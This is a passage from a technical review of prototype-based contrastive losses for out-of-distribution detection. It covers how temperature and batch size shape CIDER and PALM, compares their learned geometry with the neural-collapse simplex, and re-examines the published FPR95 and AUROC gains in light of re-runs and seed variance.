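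Very small batches also prevent the dispersion loss from moving some prototypes in a given step. With 128 randomly chosen images, a batch lacks about 28 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes on average, so no current embedding contributes to the prototypes of those classes. With 512 images, a batch lacks fewer than one class on average.

CIDER outperforms SupCon at every batch size, which Ming and colleagues attribute to the information that prototypes retain from earlier batches. This explanation works for α = 0.95 on CIFAR-100, but not for α = 0.5, the value used for the main results, because a typical prototype then retains almost none of that information. If the batch-size runs also used α = 0.5, CIDER's advantage must come from something else, such as the dispersion loss itself.

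Ming and colleagues found that detection was worse with an initial learning rate of 0.1 than with the default of 0.5. The learning rate scales the steps from both losses equally, whereas α changes only the gradients that pass through the prototypes. A higher learning rate therefore cannot restore the balance between dispersion and compactness when α is too large.

### How temperature changes the loss

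Suppose an embedding has a cosine of 0.9 with its own prototype and 0.1 with each of nine others. Its compactness loss is

$$\log\big(1 + 9\exp(-0.8/\tau)\big)$$

The image's loss is 0.003 at τ = 0.1 and 1.04 at τ = 0.5. At the lower temperature, the loss is so close to zero that training hardly moves the image's embedding. At the higher temperature, the softmax still gives the wrong classes a combined probability of 65%, and the gradient on the embedding is about 43 times as large.

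At τ = 0.5, no arrangement of ten classes can bring the loss close to zero. Even if every embedding coincided with its prototype and the prototypes formed a regular simplex, the loss would be 0.68 and the correct class would have a probability of only 51%. Training would therefore keep adjusting the embeddings of images that are already well placed, and these images would contribute most of the gradient. At a low temperature, the gradient comes mainly from images that the network still confuses with another class.

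Temperature affects pairs of prototypes in the same way. Suppose there are 100 classes, and the leopard prototype has a cosine of 0.5 with the tiger prototype and 0 with the other 98. At τ = 0.1, the tiger prototype receives 60% of the weight in the leopard's term of the dispersion loss. At τ = 0.5, it receives only 2.7%, even though it is the only prototype too close to the leopard prototype.

At very high temperatures, the dispersion loss depends almost entirely on the average cosine between prototypes. That average can reach its minimum even when some classes share a prototype, as in the example of four classes at two poles in the discussion of DHE. A low temperature prevents this because the loss then mainly pushes the closest prototypes apart. The limit of very low temperature has a different geometry, which matters most when there are many classes.

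### Measured effects of temperature

Ming and colleagues found that CIDER detected unknown images better at relatively low temperatures. They cite earlier work on contrastive losses, in which a low temperature gives larger gradients to the most confusing examples. CIDER uses the same temperature τ in both of its losses, so their experiment cannot separate the temperature's effect on compactness from its effect on dispersion.

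The next table combines Lu and colleagues' figures for PALM on CIFAR-100 with two calculations for the simpler case of one prototype per class. The fourth column shows how close an image must be to its prototype for the correct class to reach a probability of 99%, if the 99 other prototypes are at right angles to the image. The last column shows the tiger prototype's share of the repulsion in the example above.

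| τ | FPR95 | AUROC | Angle for 99% probability | Nearest class's share of repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.70 | 87.51 | 63° | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 28.02 | 93.82 | 23° | 60% |
| 0.2 | 52.88 | 84.74 | impossible | 11% |
| 0.3 | 76.82 | 75.18 | impossible | 5% |

The calculations suggest why very low and very high temperatures could both do badly. At τ = 0.05, the loss almost stops pulling an image toward its prototype while the two are still 63 degrees apart, so classes can remain loose. At 0.2 and above, the loss keeps pulling on images that are already well placed and spreads its repulsion over so many classes that similar ones separate only weakly. These calculations can explain the pattern only in part, because detection depends on the penultimate features rather than the embeddings.

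Lu and colleagues do not say which of PALM's two temperatures they varied. It was most likely the one in the mixture loss, because they mark 0.1 as the default and the contrastive loss uses 0.5 by default.

The differences of more than 20 points are at least five times the standard deviation reported for PALM. But the table seems to show only one run per temperature, and Cheng and colleagues' control run of PALM had a similarly high FPR95 without any change in temperature, so chance could explain part of the poor results at 0.05 and 0.2. The result at 0.3 is much worse than any of these and is stronger evidence that temperature matters.

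The learning rate may also affect the result. Early in training, when the softmax gives the correct class a low probability, the gradient is roughly proportional to $1/\tau$. Raising τ from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore makes the first steps about three times smaller. Neither paper describes adjusting the learning rate to compensate, so a temperature that performs poorly at one learning rate might do better at another.

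### PALM's two temperatures

The higher temperature in PALM's contrastive loss makes it push classes apart on average instead of concentrating on the closest ones. This may help explain the collisions that APEX reports between prototypes of similar classes.

Suppose a PALM prototype is nearly identical to one prototype of another class and at right angles to the other 593. At τ = 0.5, the nearly identical prototype accounts for only 1.2% of the repulsion, compared with 97% at τ = 0.1. Most of the push between the two also disappears when the update rescales them to length one, and α = 0.999 makes the rest about a thousand times weaker. The contrastive loss can therefore do little to separate nearly identical prototypes, although separating classes is one of its purposes.

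Lowering the contrastive temperature to 0.1 would direct the push at the right pairs, but the push would still be weak unless α were also lowered. A lower α would make the assignments less consistent. Lu and colleagues do not report results for different combinations of α and the contrastive temperature, so it is unclear whether PALM could avoid collisions without losing the benefit of slow prototypes.

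## How the geometry differs from the neural-collapse simplex

CIDER and DHE use a separate dispersion loss to spread their prototypes. Ordinary classifiers have no such loss, but their classes also form tight, evenly spaced clusters if training continues long enough, which is called neural collapse. When the embedding has enough dimensions, the dispersion loss is lowest at the same arrangement, a simplex. The differences are in how close trained networks come to the simplex, in which layer, and on which images. Evidence is mixed on whether coming closer improves detection.

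### The four properties

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of network on seven image datasets with cross-entropy. They kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In this late phase, they observed four trends in the penultimate features and the final classifier:

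- NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class converge to their class mean.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex: after subtraction of the global mean, the class means have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, as large as possible.
- NC3, self-duality: the classifier's weight vectors point in the same directions as the centred class means.
- NC4, nearest class centre: the classifier picks the class whose mean is closest.

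In symbols, let $m_c$ be the mean feature of class $c$ and $m$ the mean of all class means. NC2 then says that for any two classes

$$\tilde m_c^\top \tilde m_{c'} \to -\frac{1}{C-1}, \qquad \tilde m_c = \frac{m_c - m}{\lVert m_c - m\rVert}$$

Papyan and colleagues took all these measurements on training images and used no random crops or other augmentation. CIDER and its successors train on augmented copies, which makes complete collapse harder because every crop of an image has to land on the same point.

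### The dispersion loss has the same ideal

CIDER's dispersion loss has a lower bound that only a simplex reaches. The proof takes two steps. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so for each class $i$

$$\log\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(\mu_i^\top\mu_j/\tau) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{(C-1)\tau}\sum_{j\ne i}\mu_i^\top\mu_j$$

Averaging over the classes turns the right-hand side into the mean cosine between prototypes, divided by $\tau$. The squared length of the sum of all prototypes cannot be negative, and this limits how low the mean cosine can go:

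$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert\sum_i\mu_i\rVert^2 - C}{C(C-1)\tau} \;\ge\; -\frac{1}{(C-1)\tau}$$

The first inequality is an equality only if each prototype has the same cosine with all the others. Cosine is symmetric, so all pairs must then share one value. The second is an equality only if the prototypes sum to zero, which makes that value $-1/(C-1)$. This is the simplex that DHE fixes in advance. Its angles are 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 degrees for a hundred. Its $C$ vectors span $C-1$ dimensions, so it exists only if $C \le d+1$.

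The first step rules out merged classes. The four classes placed at two poles in the discussion of DHE satisfy the second condition, but at $\tau = 0.1$ their dispersion loss is about 8.9, whereas a simplex of four classes reaches −3.3.

### Other losses share the minimum

Cross-entropy leads to the same arrangement if features and class weights all have length one. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the only global minima are then neural-collapse solutions, and that every other critical point is a saddle from which the loss can still decrease. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf and colleagues, 2021) finds that SupCon's minimum also places every class at a vertex of a simplex.

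These theorems assume an idealised network. Yaras and colleagues treat the features as free variables, as if training could move each image's feature independently. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022), which restates the SupCon result, gives its assumptions as normalised outputs, at most $d+1$ classes and an "infinitely powerful" encoder.

CIDER's compactness loss is a cross-entropy of this kind, with its prototypes restricted to averages of embeddings. A collapsed simplex satisfies that restriction, because the average of identical embeddings is the embedding itself. The compactness loss alone therefore has its minimum at the simplex, and adding the dispersion loss does not move that minimum.

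The dispersion loss makes training push more strongly toward the simplex. Take ten fully collapsed classes at $\tau = 0.1$, with equal angles between them. If the angle grows from 75.5 degrees, the average for SupCon on CIFAR-10, to the simplex's 96.4 degrees, the compactness loss falls only from 0.0050 to 0.0001, so training with compactness alone can barely reduce the loss by widening the angle. The dispersion loss falls from 2.5 to −1.1 over the same range.

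Even with the dispersion loss, CIDER did not reach the minimum. Its prototypes were 87.5 degrees apart on average, which corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.043. By the first inequality, the dispersion loss at those prototypes is at least 0.43, about 1.5 above the lower bound.

### What subtracting the mean hides

Papyan and colleagues subtract the global mean before measuring angles, but Ming and colleagues do not, so comparing CIDER's 87.5 degrees with the simplex's 96.4 degrees is a misleading test of whether neural collapse has occurred. Subtracting the mean can turn a much smaller angle into 96.4 degrees.

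Suppose that all pairs of prototypes have the same cosine $a < 1$, and let $m$ be the mean of the prototypes. Each prototype then has the same inner product with $m$, and this equals the squared length of $m$:

$$\mu_i^\top m = \lVert m\rVert^2 = \frac{1+(C-1)a}{C}$$

Subtracting $m$ from both prototypes of a pair gives

$$(\mu_i-m)^\top(\mu_j-m) = a-\lVert m\rVert^2 = -\frac{1-a}{C}, \qquad \lVert\mu_i-m\rVert^2 = 1-\lVert m\rVert^2 = \frac{(C-1)(1-a)}{C}$$

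The cosine between two centred prototypes is their inner product divided by their squared norm. Both contain the factor $1-a$, where $a$ is the cosine before centring, so it cancels and leaves $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ prototypes, whatever the original angle was. Ten prototypes can be 87.5, 60 or even 5 degrees apart and still satisfy NC2, as long as all the pairwise angles are equal.

CIDER's angles could be unequal and still have the published average of 87.5 degrees. For example, this would happen if the ten classes formed five similar pairs, such as cat and dog, with 60 degrees within each pair and 90.8 degrees between classes from different pairs. After centring, the angles would be about 65 and 100 degrees, which is far from the equal angles of a simplex.

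Averaging the angles after centring would not show whether NC2 holds either. Centred vectors always sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their mean pairwise cosine is $-1/(C-1)$ in any arrangement. Testing NC2 requires measuring how much the cosines vary from pair to pair, which Ming and colleagues do not report for CIDER.

Neural collapse describes the shape of an arrangement but not its size or position. On a sphere of fixed radius, prototypes with equal cosines form a regular simplex, which is smaller the further its centre is from the sphere's centre. The dispersion loss favours both this shape and the largest possible size.

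The next table gives estimates of these quantities, based on the average angles that Ming and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The second column is the length of $m$. The third is the root-mean-square distance between prototypes, relative to a full-size simplex. The fourth compares the variance within classes with the variance between class means.

| Training loss | Length of the mean | Distance between prototypes | Within-class ÷ between-class variance |
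|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.67 | 74% | 0.38 |
| SupCon | 0.57 | 82% | 0.24 |
| CIDER | 0.37 | 93% | 0.18 |
| Full collapse to a centred simplex | 0 | 100% | 0 |

By these estimates, CIDER is closer to the ideal than SupCon in every column, but its classes still have a clear spread.

### Spread on new images

Ming and colleagues measured the angles on test images, so the remaining spread does not show that CIDER's training images failed to collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the collapse that Papyan and colleagues had found on training images, but reported that it does not occur on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The spread of CIDER's training images could therefore be much smaller than 21 degrees.

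For detection, the spread on new images matters more than the spread on training images, because the detector's threshold must accept 95% of unseen ID inputs. If training images collapse to a point while test images stay spread out, the threshold must be loose enough for the test images, so collapse on the training set does not tighten it.

Collapse on the training set also changes what the two usual scores measure. If collapse were complete, all stored features of a class would coincide, so the KNN score's distance to the $k$-th neighbour would be the distance to the nearest class mean, as long as $k$ is no larger than the number of stored features per class. The Mahalanobis score would be undefined, because it divides by the within-class variance, which would be zero. Just before complete collapse, tiny and possibly accidental differences between training images would determine the weight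 of each direction.

### Averages in place of weights

NC3 was surprising because nothing in an ordinary classifier forces the weights to match the class means. In CIDER the match is nearly automatic, because prototypes replace the weights in the loss and are moving averages of the embeddings. NC4 also follows for the classifier implied by the compactness loss, since it always picks the nearest prototype. We would therefore learn something new about a network trained with CIDER only by measuring NC1 and NC2.

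In DHE the prototypes are fixed, so NC2 holds for them before training starts. Training determines whether the class averages line up with the prototypes, as NC3 requires.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, independently proposed a classifier that resembles CIDER's prototypes. They reasoned from NC3 that learned weights end up at the class means, so they replaced the weights with moving averages of the class means in each batch. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was comparable to that of a learned classifier. When they fine-tuned a pre-trained network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 98.00% with averages and 97.00% with learned weights. On STL10, whose photographs come from a different source, the figures were 90.67% and 87.42%. The STL10 test measured recognition of familiar kinds of object, so it is not direct evidence about detecting unknown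 classes.

### The layer before the head

Papyan and colleagues studied the penultimate features, whereas CIDER and PALM apply their losses to the projection head's output. A head with a non-linear layer can map many inputs to the same output, so its embeddings can collapse while the penultimate features still vary.

The penultimate features of a standard ResNet also cannot form a centred simplex. They are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative, and the angle between two class means never exceeds 90 degrees. The class means of these features, which a KNN score usually compares, therefore cannot reach the 96.4 degrees that DHE enforces between prototypes in the head. NC2 can hold in this layer only because its definition subtracts the mean.

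Harun and colleagues measured neural collapse in the encoder and projector of networks whose projector is a fixed simplex. For a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, their measure of NC1, which falls as classes become tighter, was 0.393 in the projector and 2.175 in the encoder. They used an extra loss to keep the encoder's features varied, so a gap this large may not be typical, but one layer can be far more collapsed than the next.

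### PALM's 600 prototypes

A simplex in 128 dimensions has at most 129 vertices, so PALM's 600 distinct prototypes for CIFAR-100 cannot form one. They could if the six prototypes for each class merged, leaving 100 vertices. PALM's prototype contrastive loss favours this merging, but the rest of the method counteracts it.

Keeping a class's groups even partly separate conflicts with NC1. A class with two tight groups 40 degrees apart has a within-class variance of about 0.12, nearly as large as that of a CIDER class on CIFAR-10, and tightening the groups further would barely reduce it. A low NC1 value would indicate that PALM's extra prototypes had become redundant, while a high value could mean that the groups are either distinct or loose.

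No published study appears to have applied the four collapse measures to networks trained with CIDER or PALM. The closest evidence comes from the APEX paper, in which Peng and colleagues counted collisions between prototypes of different classes in a PALM model. Those prototypes would be 90.6 degrees apart in a merged simplex, so the model was not close to one.

### More classes than a simplex can hold

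With 1,000 classes in 128 dimensions, where no simplex exists, the mean cosine can still reach its minimum of −1/999, since that only requires the prototypes to sum to zero. But the cosines can no longer all be equal. The matrix of all inner products between prototypes has a trace of $C$ and at most $d$ non-zero eigenvalues, so the squares of its entries add up to at least $C^2/d$. The average squared cosine between different prototypes is therefore at least

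$$\frac{C/d-1}{C-1} \approx 0.0068$$

The cosine between a typical pair is thus at least 0.083 in absolute value, which is almost five degrees from a right angle. For random directions, the typical value is 0.088. With this many classes, optimising the arrangement brings the average pair hardly any closer to a right angle than random placement does, but it can still move the closest pairs further apart.

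At $\tau = 0.1$, a rough second-order estimate of the dispersion loss is about 0.39 for random prototypes and at best about 0.33 for optimised ones. With 100 classes, the loss could fall much further, from a similar starting value to −0.10.

Jiang and colleagues extend neural collapse to this case. They study cross-entropy with unit-length features and weights in the limit of zero temperature, where the loss depends only on the worst-classified image and its strongest competing class. They prove that the optimal weights form a "softmax code", which maximises the smallest distance between any weight vector and the convex hull of the others. The convex hull contains all weighted averages of those vectors, so each class's weight vector must be far from mixtures of the others as well as from each of them.

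For up to $d+1$ classes, a softmax code is the simplex, and in two dimensions it consists of evenly spaced points on the circle. For more than $d+1$ and up to $2d$ classes, the best possible distance is exactly 1, and vectors along the positive and negative coordinate axes achieve it. In 128 dimensions, up to 256 classes can therefore all be at least 90 degrees apart, almost as far as in a simplex. For more than $2d$ classes in higher dimensions, Jiang and colleagues prove only bounds. For 1,000 classes in 128 dimensions, the best possible distance is between their lower bound of about 0.44 and 1.

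The theory was tested on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with its features reduced to ten dimensions. At low temperatures, the features collapsed to their class means, the weights aligned with those means, and the arrangement approached a softmax code. Low temperatures were also necessary for high test accuracy.

The proofs concern cross-entropy, and the dispersion loss has a slightly different limit. As the temperature falls, the sum over other classes is increasingly dominated by its largest term:

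$$\lim_{\tau\to 0}\tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i}\max_{j\ne i}\mu_i^\top\mu_j$$

Mettes and colleagues placed their fixed prototypes by directly minimising the average cosine between each prototype and its nearest neighbour. A softmax code maximises the distance for the worst-placed class, while minimising this average can leave a few classes close together if enough others move apart.

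With many classes, CIDER's temperature is too high for the low-temperature limit to be a good approximation. For each class, $\tau$ times the logarithm in the loss can be up to $\tau\log(C-1)$ below the largest cosine. With 1,000 classes and $\tau = 0.1$, that gap is 0.69, several times larger than the differences between typical cosines. The loss therefore still depends on all the other classes rather than just the nearest one.

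Without a simplex, it also matters which class gets which position. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with two-dimensional features on four classes (automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs), for which the best positions are the corners of a square. In all five runs, the learned classifier put cats and dogs at neighbouring corners. When they fixed each class's corner in advance, accuracy was 89.95% with cats and dogs at opposite corners, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two assignments. A method that fixes its prototypes before training, as DHE does, would require this choice for 1,000 classes in 128 dimensions.

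### Does a tighter collapse improve detection?

Scaling features to length one during training appears to speed up collapse and improve detection. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) added this step to standard ResNets in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Collapse set in earlier, and the networks performed at least as well at detection as an existing benchmark method after a small fraction of that method's training time. The worst results over several random starts also improved substantially. Haas et al. do not claim that collapse is the sole reason for the improvement in detection.

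In their follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) suggest a different mechanism. They normalise the features in training but use the length of the raw feature vector as the detection score. In ordinary training, neural collapse makes these lengths nearly equal, which removes differences between images of the same class. With normalisation, the loss depends only on direction, so the lengths can differ.

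The gradient is always at right angles to the raw feature vector, so each training step makes the vector slightly longer, just as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either of the other sides. Images whose features change most during training end up with the longest vectors. Haas and colleagues interpret a long vector as a sign that the input is familiar to the network. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs reached an AUROC of 97.4% on SVHN and 88.7% on CIFAR-100.

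This weakens the case that the simplex itself explains the gain, since collapse of the normalised features does not constrain the lengths.

Harun and colleagues tested the link more directly by changing the projector of a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They used the energy score and averaged FPR95 over eight unknown datasets. Low NC1 means tight classes, and low NC2 means an arrangement close to a simplex.

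| Projector | NC1 | NC2 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 0.498 | 0.515 | 74.00 |
| Fixed simplex weights, no normalisation | 0.579 | 0.538 | 68.93 |
| Fixed simplex weights, normalised | 0.393 | 0.490 | 65.10 |
| As above, with one layer instead of two | 0.375 | 0.649 | 87.37 |
| As above, two layers but wider | 0.320 | 0.667 | 69.73 |

The third row is their default. It has tighter classes, an arrangement closer to a simplex and better detection than either of the first two rows, which supports their claim. The other comparisons do not fit the claim. The fixed projector without normalisation has looser classes than the trainable one but detects unknown images better. The single-layer projector has tighter classes than the default, yet its FPR95 is 22 points higher.

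The wider projector is even further from a simplex than the single layer but does 18 points better, so distance from the simplex probably doesn't explain the single layer's poor result. Depth and width also change the network in other ways, so the table cannot isolate the effect of geometry. In a small vision transformer, the full method had an FPR95 of 83.16%, compared with 90.17% for a standard network, even though its NC1 was slightly worse.

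The correlation between collapse and detection across the layers of one network is also hard to interpret, because later layers are more collapsed but also contain more processed information about the class, which could itself improve detection. Sun and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they compared layers in a SupCon network, with the earlier layer doing better, but they scored images by distance, while Harun and colleagues used class outputs.

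Ray (2026) reports in *Don't Collapse Your Features* that tighter classes can worsen out-of-distribution detection. Adding CenterLoss, a term that pulls features toward their class centre, to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 improved classification but lowered average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%. Ray argues that overly tight clusters compress the margins between classes and distort the covariance used to compute the Mahalanobis distance.

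The result is weak evidence against CIDER, partly because the drop is just over one point. One of the three unknown test sets was SVHN, and Ray had trained the last stage of the detector on other SVHN images, so the experiment did not test only unseen kinds of data. CenterLoss also doesn't push classes apart, whereas CIDER does so while tightening each class.

A layout without equal spacing can also detect OOD inputs well. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) arranges the known classes according to a hierarchy, so that related classes lie closer together than unrelated ones. It uses hyperbolic space, where the amount of room grows rapidly with distance from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree. The paper reports better far-OOD detection than CIDER and PALM, and near-OOD detection on a par with PALM. Some of the gain may come from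 the hyperbolic space and a different loss rather than from the spacing of the classes.

### What tight classes may discard

In a fully collapsed class, every training image has the same embedding, so the embedding cannot encode anything that varies within the class. A network that maps all cats to one point, for example, discards coat colour. If a fox differs from a ginger-and-white cat mainly in features that also vary among cats, its embedding may land on the cat vertex, where no distance-based score could detect it. Haas and colleagues argue more generally that cross-entropy favours information about the class over information about the individual image.

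Training on a narrow range of images may make the problem worse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) finds a severe loss of rank in networks trained on a single domain, meaning that their features use only a few of the available directions. An unknown input can differ from the training images in many ways that such features cannot capture.

Even under collapse, a network can keep a feature that all cats share, such as the shape of the muzzle, without adding to the spread of the class. If the fox has a different muzzle, its embedding can fall outside the cat cluster, and a tighter cluster makes that difference easier to see. But the loss does not particularly reward keeping such a feature if other features already identify cats, so detecting the fox depends largely on what the encoder happens to retain.

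Collapse also constrains only the embeddings of training images. *NECO* (2023) proposes that clusters of unknown images become increasingly orthogonal to the simplex of known classes as training continues, and builds a detection score on that tendency. An unknown image orthogonal to every class mean is far from all of them. CIDER's results on CIFAR-10 are compatible with this, since many unknown images lay farther from every prototype than a point between two classes could.

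However, orthogonality of a whole cluster is a weaker property than orthogonality of each image. The vertices of a simplex sum to zero, so if unknown images were divided evenly among the known classes, each exactly on a class mean, their average would be zero. The average can therefore be close to zero even when the cluster contains images that no detector would catch. Near-OOD images are the most likely to fall on a class mean, because they share many features with one particular class.

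Harun and colleagues' combination of a collapsed projector and a varied encoder is a practical compromise. Their loss for keeping the encoder varied lowered the FPR95 measured at the projector from 67.46% to 65.10%. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which also weakened collapse in the encoder, lowered it from 69.47% to 65.10%. These small improvements suggest that tight classes help most when the layers before them still carry information not needed for classification.

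## How large the detection gains are under equal conditions

Geometry is an unreliable guide to detection, so the methods have to be judged by their measured error rates. Published comparisons often mix different scores, training settings and versions of the same paper. With the score held fixed on CIFAR-100, CIDER's FPR95 is still about 13 points lower than SupCon's, and PALM's is more than 10 points lower than CIDER's. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, CIDER and PALM gain little or nothing over SupCon. On time series, CIDER has a slightly higher FPR95 than SupCon. When CIFAR-100 is the training set, an ordinary classifier reaches a higher AUROC than CIDER or PALM on the near-OOD images of the OpenOOD benchmark.

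### Published results and re-runs

The table gives the average FPR95, in per cent, for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on the usual five out-of-distribution datasets. It separates the results in each method's original paper from those from another group. A dash means the papers discussed here give no figure.

| Loss and score | Own paper | Own paper, three runs | Run by another group |
|---|---|---|---|
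| SupCon, KNN | – | – | 60.22 (CIDER paper), 62.21 (DHE paper) |
| SupCon, Mahalanobis | – | – | 67.16 (CIDER paper), 62.33 (DHE paper) |
| CIDER, KNN | 46.89 | 46.45 ± 2.01 | 48.89 (DHE paper) |
| CIDER, Mahalanobis | 44.39 | – | 49.37 (DHE paper) |
| DHE, KNN | 43.52 | 44.19 ± 3.7 | – |
| DHE, Mahalanobis | 44.61 | – | – |
| PALM, KNN | 30.23 | – | – |
| PALM, Mahalanobis | 28.02 | 31.34 ± 3.88 | 33.41 (APEX paper) |
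| APEX, own score | 29.32 | – | – |
| PID | 25.27 | – | – |

CIDER and PALM both did worse, by between 2 and 5.4 points, when other groups reran them. Those groups were presenting competing methods and had little reason to tune the older ones, so the true figures may lie between the two columns.

The gap between CIDER and SupCon is more reliable than either figure alone, because a group that tests both usually runs them under similar conditions. With the KNN score, CIDER leads by 13.3 points both in its own paper and in Zou and colleagues' runs. With the Mahalanobis score, it leads by 22.8 points in its own paper but only 13.0 in Zou and colleagues' runs, mostly because they got a better result from SupCon. The best estimate for this dataset is therefore a lead of about 13 points.

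### Three versions of CIDER's headline gain

CIDER's claimed improvement shrank twice between versions of the paper. In their early draft, Ming and colleagues claimed a gain of 22.5 points over SupCon, using the Mahalanobis score for both methods (67.16% against 44.65%). Almost half of that gain came from lowering the update factor α from its default of 0.95 to 0.5. The claimed gain is 19.36 points in the abstract posted online and 13.33 in the final PDF.

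The later claims use SupCon with the KNN score as the baseline, which has an FPR95 of 60.22%. CIDER's figure had improved in the meantime, so the first drop in the claimed gain is due to this stronger baseline. The second drop is due entirely to a rise in CIDER's FPR95, from about 40.86%, as implied by the claimed gain of 19.36 points, to 46.89% in the final paper.

This history also explains why the PALM paper by Lu and colleagues lists a different figure for CIDER, 40.85%. Their AUROC values for CIDER on the five unknown datasets match an earlier version of CIDER's loss ablation to the second decimal. Independent runs would not agree so closely, so Lu and colleagues evidently took the figures from that version, although they describe training settings for the competing methods. PALM's claimed lead over CIDER is therefore measured against a result that CIDER's developers later replaced with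 a worse one.

iSUN accounts for about 85% of the difference between the two CIDER results. FPR95 on this dataset is 45.97% in the PALM paper and 71.68% in CIDER's final version. The final version also has higher FPR95 on SVHN and Textures, but lower FPR95 on LSUN (16.16%, compared with 30.24% in the PALM paper).

Chance can explain much of the six-point fall in the headline claim. An intermediate version of the CIDER paper gives an average FPR95 of 44.43% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.68 points, so 40.85% probably came from a favourable run. The three-seed average in the final version is 46.45%. By these averages, CIDER's lead over SupCon fell by only two points, from 15.8 to 13.8.

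### Variation between seeds

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. When only the seed changed, the final CIDER results on iSUN had a mean of 62.16% and a standard deviation of 8.48 points. The standard deviation was 6.01 points on Textures and 5.12 on LSUN. Randomly choosing 10,000 unknown test images would add an error of at most half a point, so larger test sets would not make these comparisons much more precise.

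The average over the five datasets is steadier, with a standard deviation of 2.01 points, because a bad result on one dataset often coincides with a better one on another. If the five varied independently, we would expect a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. A claim about a single dataset therefore needs many more runs than a claim about the average.

Lu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.88 points for PALM's average over five datasets, which cannot be right. The standard deviations on the individual datasets range from 0.34 to 5.83 points and average 2.80, and the standard deviation of an average cannot exceed the average of the standard deviations. The published mean is also too high given the individual results, so PALM looks both worse and less stable than it should.

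If we accept the published figures, PALM's three-run average is 15.1 points better than CIDER's. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 7 to 23 points, because each method has only three runs. The two methods are also scored differently, PALM with the Mahalanobis score and CIDER with KNN. DHE leads CIDER by 2.3 points when both use KNN, but the standard error is 2.4, so these runs do not show that DHE is better.

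The interval is reliable only if three runs show the normal range of results. If ordinary PALM training can end at 54.02%, as Cheng and colleagues' control network did, three seeds are far too few. Ming and colleagues repeated the runs for CIDER but not for SupCon, so we also do not know how much the SupCon baseline varies.

### The same score for PALM and CIDER

The main comparison in the PALM paper uses the Mahalanobis score for PALM but KNN for CIDER. Lu and colleagues also report PALM with KNN, which allows a fairer comparison. When both methods use KNN, PALM's lead falls from 12.8 to 10.6 points in FPR95 and from 4.5 to 2.8 points in AUROC. CIDER is then slightly better on Textures, with an FPR95 of 35.55% against PALM's 37.04%.

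Replacing the outdated CIDER result has the opposite effect. PALM leads CIDER's final figures by 16.7 points with KNN and 16.4 points with Mahalanobis. The lead is still 11.0 points when CIDER's best published Mahalanobis result is compared with the APEX group's weaker run of PALM. PALM's advantage therefore did not come from the mismatched scores in the original table.

The training settings differ as well, most clearly in weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step. Ming and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁴ for CIDER, and Lu and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶ for PALM. Over 500 epochs, a weight that received no other gradient would lose about 11% of its size at PALM's setting and nearly all of it at CIDER's.

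This difference in weight decay could matter because most layers of a ResNet feed into batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of the weights' overall size. Weight decay then mainly affects how much each training step changes the weights' direction. Without it, the weights grow, and steps of the same length change their direction less. Neither paper trains its method with the other's value, so the effect on detection is unknown.

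PALM also changes the number of prototypes, how images are assigned to them and how fast they are updated, so the lead of more than 10 points can only be attributed to the training recipe as a whole. Running CIDER with PALM's weight decay, and PALM with CIDER's, would be an easy way to test whether weight decay explains the lead.

### Near-OOD images

The five usual datasets almost exclusively test far-OOD detection, but Lu and colleagues also report results on the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives their reported AUROC in per cent. The simplest detector in the table, maximum softmax probability, uses only the highest class probability of an ordinary classifier.

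| Training data and unknown images | Maximum softmax probability | KNN | NPOS | CIDER | PALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.27 | 80.18 | 78.35 | 73.10 | 76.89 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.76 | 82.40 | 82.29 | 80.49 | 92.97 |
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.03 | 90.64 | 89.78 | 90.71 | 92.96 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.73 | 92.96 | 94.07 | 94.71 | 98.09 |

On CIFAR-100, PALM is more than 15 points better than maximum softmax probability on far-OOD images but 3.4 points worse on near-OOD images. CIDER is 2.7 points better than the same baseline on far-OOD and 7.2 points worse on near-OOD. Lu and colleagues describe PALM as superior to previous methods on both training datasets, but this is not true of the near-OOD results on CIFAR-100.

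Distance scores in general cannot explain CIDER's poor result. The KNN detector in the table, which appears to use an ordinary classifier's features, beats CIDER on both the same near-OOD images, with an AUROC of 80.18%, and the far-OOD images. The paper does not list each detector's network and training length, so some of these differences may come from the set-up.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, PALM improves near-OOD detection by 4.9 points over maximum softmax probability and by 2.3 over KNN, while CIDER is level with KNN. The near-OOD weakness is therefore specific to CIFAR-100 in these results. One possible reason is that an unknown class is more likely to resemble a known one when there are a hundred known classes. For example, CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, wolves and leopards, each of which resembles a class in CIFAR-10.

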